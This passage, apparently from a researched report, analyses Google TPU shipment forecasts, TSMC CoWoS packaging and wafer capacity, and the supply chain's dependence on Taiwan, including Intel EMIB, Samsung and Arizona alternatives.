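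Optimism is probably the main reason for the gap. Peddie notes in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that production forecasts for 2026 doubled from about 2 million to about 4 million. Output has also grown quickly, but current evidence suggests it will reach only about 3 million for the year. Fubon's caution looks justified, whether or not packaging caused the shortfall.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

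Analysts disagree even more about later years.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, Broadcom only (MEXC) | 3.7 million | More than 5 million | Not given |
| Forecasts cited by Peddie | About 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| GF Securities (Duprey) | 4.5 million | 8.8 million | Not given |
| Kuo (凤凰网) | Not given | 8 to 9 million | 14 to 15 million |
| *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* | About 4.3 million | Not given | More than 35 million |

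UBS's 2027 forecast dates from February and is probably out of date. The bank has since raised its estimate of Broadcom's AI revenue for fiscal 2027 to $145 billion, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom and Google Extend TPU Pact to 2031*. That is $30 billion more than Broadcom expects.

Kuo's numbers deserve the most weight because they are recent and allow for limits on supply. Even so, shipments of 8 million in 2027 would be more than two and a half times the likely total for 2026. Kuo expects shipments to keep growing to between 16 and 18 million in 2029.

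TechSpot reports that Fubon, previously cautious, now expects Google to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, when Nvidia might ship 12.4 million data-centre GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with Kuo's forecast that OpenAI will need about 12 million of the 8t and Anthropic about 14 million of the 8i over 2028 and 2029. Those 26 million chips would come out of total shipments of 30 to 33 million, leaving only 4 to 7 million for the ninth generation across both years.

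The forecast of 35 million for 2028 is more than twice Kuo's. It may count something other than finished chips, such as individual dies. Nvidia used to count dies, and Epoch AI points out that its chief executive's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs referred to dies, with two in each package. According to TechSpot, the TPU v9 will have four compute dies, so counting dies would quadruple the total.

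### From chips to packaging wafers

TSMC measures packaging capacity in wafers, and one wafer holds many packages. Epoch AI converts chips into CoWoS wafers with this formula:

wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The size of the interposer determines how many packages fit on a wafer. In a rough estimate for Ironwood, the eight memory stacks take up about 970 square millimetres, at the standard 11 by 11 millimetres each. The processor and input/output dies take up a little more than the reticle limit of about 850 square millimetres. With some space between the parts, the interposer would be about 45 millimetres square, and 24 would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At a yield of 97%, a million Ironwoods would need about 43,000 wafers.

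Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips used 51,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 81,000 in 2025, when most TPUs were smaller than Ironwood. Google's 2025 total was about 13% of the world's supply, while Nvidia used 377,000 wafers, or about 59%. Global Semi Research and SemiWiki arrived at nearly the same figures for Google. JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers, but it counted everything Broadcom ordered, which could include Meta's chips.

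TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI relies on these industry estimates, the last of which is a forecast:

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 90,000 to 110,000 |

If TSMC's packaging capacity grew steadily during 2026, it could process about a million wafers over the year. About 2.9 million TPUs the size of Ironwood would take about 125,000 of those wafers. Google's share would be about 12%, almost the same as in 2025, because TSMC has expanded packaging capacity roughly as fast as Google has expanded TPU production.

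GF Securities' forecast of 8.8 million TPUs in 2027 would require about 380,000 wafers if each were the size of Ironwood, as many as Nvidia used for all its AI chips in 2025. Even if TSMC kept its packaging capacity at 100,000 wafers a month throughout 2027, Google would need almost a third of it.

MediaTek would need a large part of this capacity. Neither TSMC nor MediaTek has published an allocation for 2027, but Kuo's estimates leave room for 3 to 5 million 8t chips that year. If 30 of these smaller packages fit on a wafer, MediaTek would need 100,000 to 170,000 wafers, more than the entire TPU programme used in 2025. Broadcom has been ordering at that scale for years, whereas MediaTek is still delivering its first TPU, so Morgan Stanley's warning about MediaTek's packaging risks seems reasonable.

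### What limits output

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the four companies' share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

Memory became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. The same four companies used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% figure depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory, and Epoch AI considers its annual estimates more reliable. But SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, which confirms that there was a shortage.

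Google was less exposed to this shortage than Nvidia in 2025. It used 13% of CoWoS supply but only about 8% of HBM by value, whereas Nvidia used 69% of the HBM. That advantage is shrinking, because each 8i needs 50% more memory than an Ironwood. Epoch AI's figures exclude any memory that Google or its partners had stockpiled, so they probably understate Google's use.

Google's chips took about an eighth of CoWoS supply in 2025, through Broadcom, an established TSMC customer. This weakens Fubon's case that packaging is the limit in 2026. As Zuhair presents it, Fubon's reasoning is that Apple and Nvidia had already booked TSMC's capacity, and that Google was at the back of the queue because it was a relatively new high-volume customer.

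Google's packaging supply also depends on which type of CoWoS its TPUs use. Epoch AI's model assumes that they use CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L. In mid-2025, unsold CoWoS-S inventory was building up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. If TPUs do use CoWoS-S, the shortage affecting Nvidia did not necessarily affect Google. TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, but Google could have reserved a large amount of that capacity.

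It is less clear whether 3-nanometre wafers became scarce in 2026. In 2025 the four chip designers used only 10% to 12% of advanced logic wafers, according to two analyses by Epoch AI, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. TSMC's 3-nanometre output also grew from about 244,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth.

TPUs need few of these wafers. If each of Ironwood's compute dies measures about 400 square millimetres and 70% of them work, the 800,000 chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 used about 17,000 wafers. That is about 4% of the number TSMC produced in the last quarter of 2025.

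A shortage is still plausible in 2026 because Nvidia is moving from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, used for its Blackwell chips, to 3 nanometres for their successor, Rubin. If Nvidia moved all the advanced wafers it used in 2025 to the newer process, they would take up about a fifth of that year's 3-nanometre output. Google would then be competing with Nvidia and Apple for the same production lines. Epoch AI's component data end in 2025, so they can't be used to confirm this.

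Tan was speaking about supply in general when he said Broadcom had secured enough for its fiscal 2027 forecast. CRN reports that he named substrates as a bottleneck, which a facility in Singapore should partly relieve in fiscal 2027. He also said the memory shortage can delay customers in deploying Broadcom's chips.

Tan also cited the availability of data-centre sites as a reason for keeping the forecast cautious. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, but Tan said customers might not have deployed all of the planned 30 gigawatts by then. Lin (2026), in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*, calls power the bottleneck as Google links more TPUs together. 新浪网's *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026) cites electricity and chip capacity as background to Google's reported change in its 2027 orders.

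Peddie puts the power for Anthropic's million TPUs at a little more than 1 gigawatt, so the 8 to 9 million chips that Kuo expects in 2027 would need at least 8 or 9 gigawatts. At the same power per chip, Anthropic's planned 5 gigawatts of the 8i would alone take nearly 5 million chips. Kuo's estimates allow for only 4 or 5 million of the 8i series that year for all customers, so either Google will get very few of them or some of Anthropic's capacity will arrive late.

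## How far TPU supply depends on Taiwan

TSMC fabricates every TPU, whichever company designed it (The Next Web, *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*). It makes the wafers in Taiwan and does nearly all of the packaging there. The other steps take place in several countries, but the parts they produce are of little use without a packaged processor.

### Where each step takes place

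Neither Google nor its suppliers publish a breakdown of TPU production by country, so the table shows where the industry does each kind of work and what that probably means for TPUs.

| Step | Main locations | Taiwan's part in TPU supply | Alternative available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Taiwan | Apparently all | None at 3 nanometres |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | Nearly all | None in volume production |
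| HBM | South Korea, with some in Taiwan and Japan | Small | Three suppliers, with little spare capacity |
| Substrates | Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia | Probably large | Several suppliers, but each must qualify for a given package |
| Testing | Taiwan and South-East Asia | Probably large | Several companies |
| Server assembly | Asia, Mexico and the United States | Unclear | Many contract manufacturers |

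Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% (85% to 95%) of the world's capacity for logic wafers at 5 nanometres and below. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's first factory (or "fab") in Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips and that the second is only now receiving its equipment. If Ironwood and the eighth-generation TPUs use 3-nanometre processes, as the best reports indicate, all of their logic wafers come from Taiwan.

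Packaging is almost as concentrated in Taiwan, and TSMC is still expanding it there. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that the town of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging centers.

Memory depends much less on Taiwan. SK Hynix had 57% of HBM revenue in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026). Both SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea. But the finished stacks must be shipped to Taiwan, where TSMC attaches them to TPUs, so a blockade would stop these shipments too.

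Adding MediaTek alongside Broadcom gives Google a second company to negotiate with, but TSMC still fabricates the TPUs that both companies help design. An earthquake that stopped TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would halt production of both the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i. MediaTek has its headquarters in Taiwan, so a crisis there could also interrupt its design work.

### Which TPU will use Intel's packaging

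The most advanced attempt to move TPU work out of Taiwan uses Intel's packaging method, EMIB. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that a Google TPU "was confirmed to adopt" EMIB (Liu, 2026, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*). The chip is most likely a ninth-generation TPU that MediaTek is designing for mass production in early 2028.

"Confirmed" is probably too strong. The Chinese version, DIGITIMES's *Google、聯發科擁抱「先進封裝多元化」 英特爾、台積電再交鋒* (2026), uses 確定, which can also mean that a plan is settled. Google had not publicly committed by November, when Microsoft became the first company to do so, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). Intel doesn't name its packaging customers until they identify themselves, according to Wccftech's *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer*.

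MediaTek came closest to confirming this. *双轨并行！联发科首度确认ASIC项目采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that MediaTek acknowledged for the first time, on its summer earnings call, that it was using EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB. *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026) identifies the chip as MediaTek's second for data centres. MediaTek did not name Google, but its first data-centre chip was due to reach volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026, which fits Google's eighth-generation TPU. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek said in November that the second project for its main customer was still on schedule for the first quarter of 2028.

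The press calls the EMIB chip Humufish. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) places it in the ninth generation, and GF Securities used the name Triggerfish for that generation. Humuhumu is Hawaiian for triggerfish, so the two names may refer to the same chip or to two versions of it. Wccftech puts Humufish in the eighth generation, but Google launched that generation without it.

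The volume comes from a June report by the technology news site The Information that Google wanted more than 3 million TPUs from Intel in 2028. Reuters could not verify the report, and its own stories differ on whether Google had placed an order. The first, carried in The Standard's *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in house chips*, says it had. A later one, in AsiaOne's *Google in talks with Samsung to make part of next-gen chip* (2026), says Google and Intel were in talks.

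TrendForce cites a calculation that the order for 3 million TPUs could cover about half of Google's output in 2028. That calculation uses a Morgan Stanley estimate of just over 6 million TPUs for 2027 and 2028 combined, which now looks far too low. If Google ships 14 to 15 million in 2028, as Kuo expects, the order would cover about a fifth.

The evidence suggests that Intel will only package these TPUs, although several accounts say it will "manufacture" them. Tom's Hardware reports that the order followed months of testing Intel's packaging, and MediaTek says it works closely with TSMC on the designs that use EMIB-T. TSMC would therefore still make the logic dies, probably in Taiwan, and ship them to Intel.

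### How EMIB compares with CoWoS

EMIB's main advantage is in large packages. The original form of CoWoS needs a bigger interposer for a bigger package, so fewer interposers fit on a wafer. About 24 fit at Ironwood's estimated size, and about 12 at twice the area. EMIB needs silicon only where two dies meet. Intel claims that EMIB uses about 90% of the material, compared with 60% for interposers, and that a 120 by 180 millimetre EMIB-T package can hold more than 12 dies of the largest printable size.

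Ironwood's dies and memory together cover just over twice the reticle limit, so it doesn't need anything that large. The ninth generation may, since it reportedly has four compute dies. Intel's comparison is less relevant if Google already uses CoWoS-L, which also relies on small bridges. TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026) says the seventh and eighth generations use CoWoS-L, while Epoch AI assumes the older CoWoS-S.

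EMIB is probably cheaper than CoWoS. The research firm Bernstein, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a processor like Nvidia's Rubin. At Epoch AI's prices of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, CoWoS would cost only about $500 to $700 for a chip the size of Ironwood, so EMIB would save less on that chip.

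A lower yield could easily cancel the saving. Suppose the dies and memory lost in each failed package cost $5,000, EMIB costs $300, and CoWoS costs $900 and succeeds 97% of the time. The cost of each good chip is:

cost per good chip = (parts + packaging) / yield

CoWoS comes to about $6,080, and EMIB is cheaper only if its yield is above 87%. If the parts cost $10,000, as they might in a larger chip, EMIB needs about 92%. Epoch AI puts CoWoS-S yields at 95% to 99% and assumes somewhat less for CoWoS-L. MediaTek calls the yield of Intel's process "very good", which is encouraging but hard to compare with a percentage. (The 70% in Shilov's November headline is for Intel's 18A fabrication process, not for EMIB.)

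CoWoS is also far more mature than EMIB for this kind of chip. Intel has used EMIB for years in its own processors, including one with 17 tiles and 12 bridges. But in June no named outside customer was using it for AI chips in volume, according to Tom's Hardware, and SK Hynix was still testing whether its memory worked reliably on it. Standard EMIB also carries power around the bridges along resistive paths, which is a problem for chips that draw a lot of current. EMIB-T fixes this by sending power up through the bridges, but Intel was not due to start producing it until 2026.

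TSMC doesn't seem worried about losing packaging work to Intel. *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases* (Liu, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that he would welcome more competitors in packaging, and suggested that tight capacity was holding back customers' growth. This makes commercial sense, because every chip that Intel packages for Google would still need TSMC's wafers. Moving packaging to Intel would therefore ease the pressure on CoWoS but leave most of the risk of depending on Taiwan.

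### Samsung and TSMC's Arizona fabs

Two other routes could move some of the wafers themselves.

| Route | Technology | TPU capacity | Start | TPU committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | EMIB-T packaging | More than 3 million chips in 2028 (reported) | Early 2028 | Probably Humufish; Google has not confirmed it |
| Samsung | 2 nm, for one supporting die | Not disclosed | 2028 at the earliest | None; talks reported |
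| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Not disclosed | Second half of 2027 | None announced |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Not disclosed | Under construction | None announced |

The Information reported in June that Samsung might make a part of Icefish, a TPU that Google is designing with MediaTek. The part would connect the processor to its memory. TSMC would still make the main compute die, on a 1.4-nanometre process according to Ferra.ru's *Google обратилась к Samsung для производства тензорных процессоров* (2026). The plan is therefore much smaller than headlines about Google leaving TSMC suggest. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* that Samsung was already short of engineers for the work and might pay another company to do some of it.

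JPMorgan doubts that Samsung will get the job, arguing that TSMC could make this die on its 3-nanometre process (Zafar, 2026, *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Google's TPU I/O Late-Stage Design, Says Report*). Wang links the die to the tenth generation, and Kuo has since said that Google replaced its earlier plans for that generation. If those plans included Icefish, the Samsung deal may have ended too.

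Even if the deal goes ahead, it would not give Google a fallback. Each Icefish would need one die from Samsung and another from TSMC, so a halt at either company would stop production. Google would be safer only if Samsung could make the same die as TSMC, and no report suggests it could.

Arizona is more promising because TSMC can run the same processes there. TSMC has raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, which would pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* says about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will eventually be there. Most of that capacity is years away. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 and has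 given no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

The second fab matters most for current TPUs. GeekRadar expects volume production of 3-nanometre chips there in the second half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) narrows this to the third quarter. Google would have to compete for capacity with customers such as Apple, which already gets 100 million chips a year from Arizona, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

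TPUs made from Arizona wafers would still depend on Taiwan unless someone also packaged them outside Taiwan. In April 2026, TSMC was in the initial stages of building its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until the plant opens, TSMC would have to send Arizona wafers to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

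Intel could fill this gap, but the dates don't fit well. MediaTek mentions its 2-nanometre work when it describes these projects, so Humufish probably uses a 2-nanometre process. TSMC plans such processes for its third Arizona fab, which will receive equipment from September 2027. If that fab then takes about as long as the second to start production, it will do so in the second half of 2028, after Humufish is due.

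### What a stoppage would do

If TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan stopped taking new work, chips already on them would keep deliveries going for about eight weeks, the usual time from the start of packaging to shipment. At the third-quarter rate of 800,000 TPUs, or about 62,000 a week, those deliveries would total roughly 490,000 chips.

This assumes that output is steady, that nobody holds a stock of finished TPUs, and that TSMC and its contractors can finish the chips already in production and ship them out of Taiwan. They might manage most of that after an earthquake, but in a blockade they could not ship anything, and deliveries would stop almost at once.

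A four-week halt would reduce output by about 250,000 TPUs, but customers would not notice for two months. With 10% spare capacity, TSMC would need 40 weeks to make up the lost work. Intel could not take over this work for Ironwood or the eighth generation unless Google's partners redesigned the packages.

Losing wafers would be far worse. Fabrication takes three to four months, and only about two weeks' worth of finished wafers are waiting for packaging at any time. If the same four-week halt also ruined every wafer in progress, TSMC would lose another 13 to 17 weeks of output while it restarted from bare silicon. The total loss would be 17 to 21 weeks, or about 1.0 to 1.3 million TPUs. This is an extreme case, since an earthquake usually destroys only some of the wafers in a fab.

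### The cost of diversifying early

These numbers support the view that concentration at TSMC is a serious risk to the supply of AI computing. Nvidia, AMD and Amazon depend on the same factories, so Google could not simply buy their chips instead after a disaster. Export controls could have the same effect as a blockade if they stopped shipments. Tariffs would do less harm. A 10% tariff on a $12,000 Ironwood would add $1,200, which Google could afford.

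A poor yield alone at another foundry would not cost Google much, which weakens the argument that TSMC's yield and scale make it expensive to go elsewhere. About 140 dies of Ironwood's likely size fit on a $20,000 wafer. If 70% of them work, the two compute dies in each chip cost about $410. At a 50% yield they would cost about $570, adding $160 to the cost of a chip that sells for $12,000.

The larger costs are in engineering and electricity. A design for TSMC's process doesn't work on Samsung's, so Google would have to pay for a second physical design, new masks and new SerDes circuits, and wait for all of them. If the second process were less efficient, each chip would do less work for the same power, which matters when power limits how many TPUs Google can run.

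Moving production to Arizona would avoid most of these problems, because TSMC could make the same design there on the same process. The 3-nanometre fab there is therefore the best early alternative for TPU wafers, even at a higher price, provided that Google's partners can reserve capacity and find packaging outside Taiwan.
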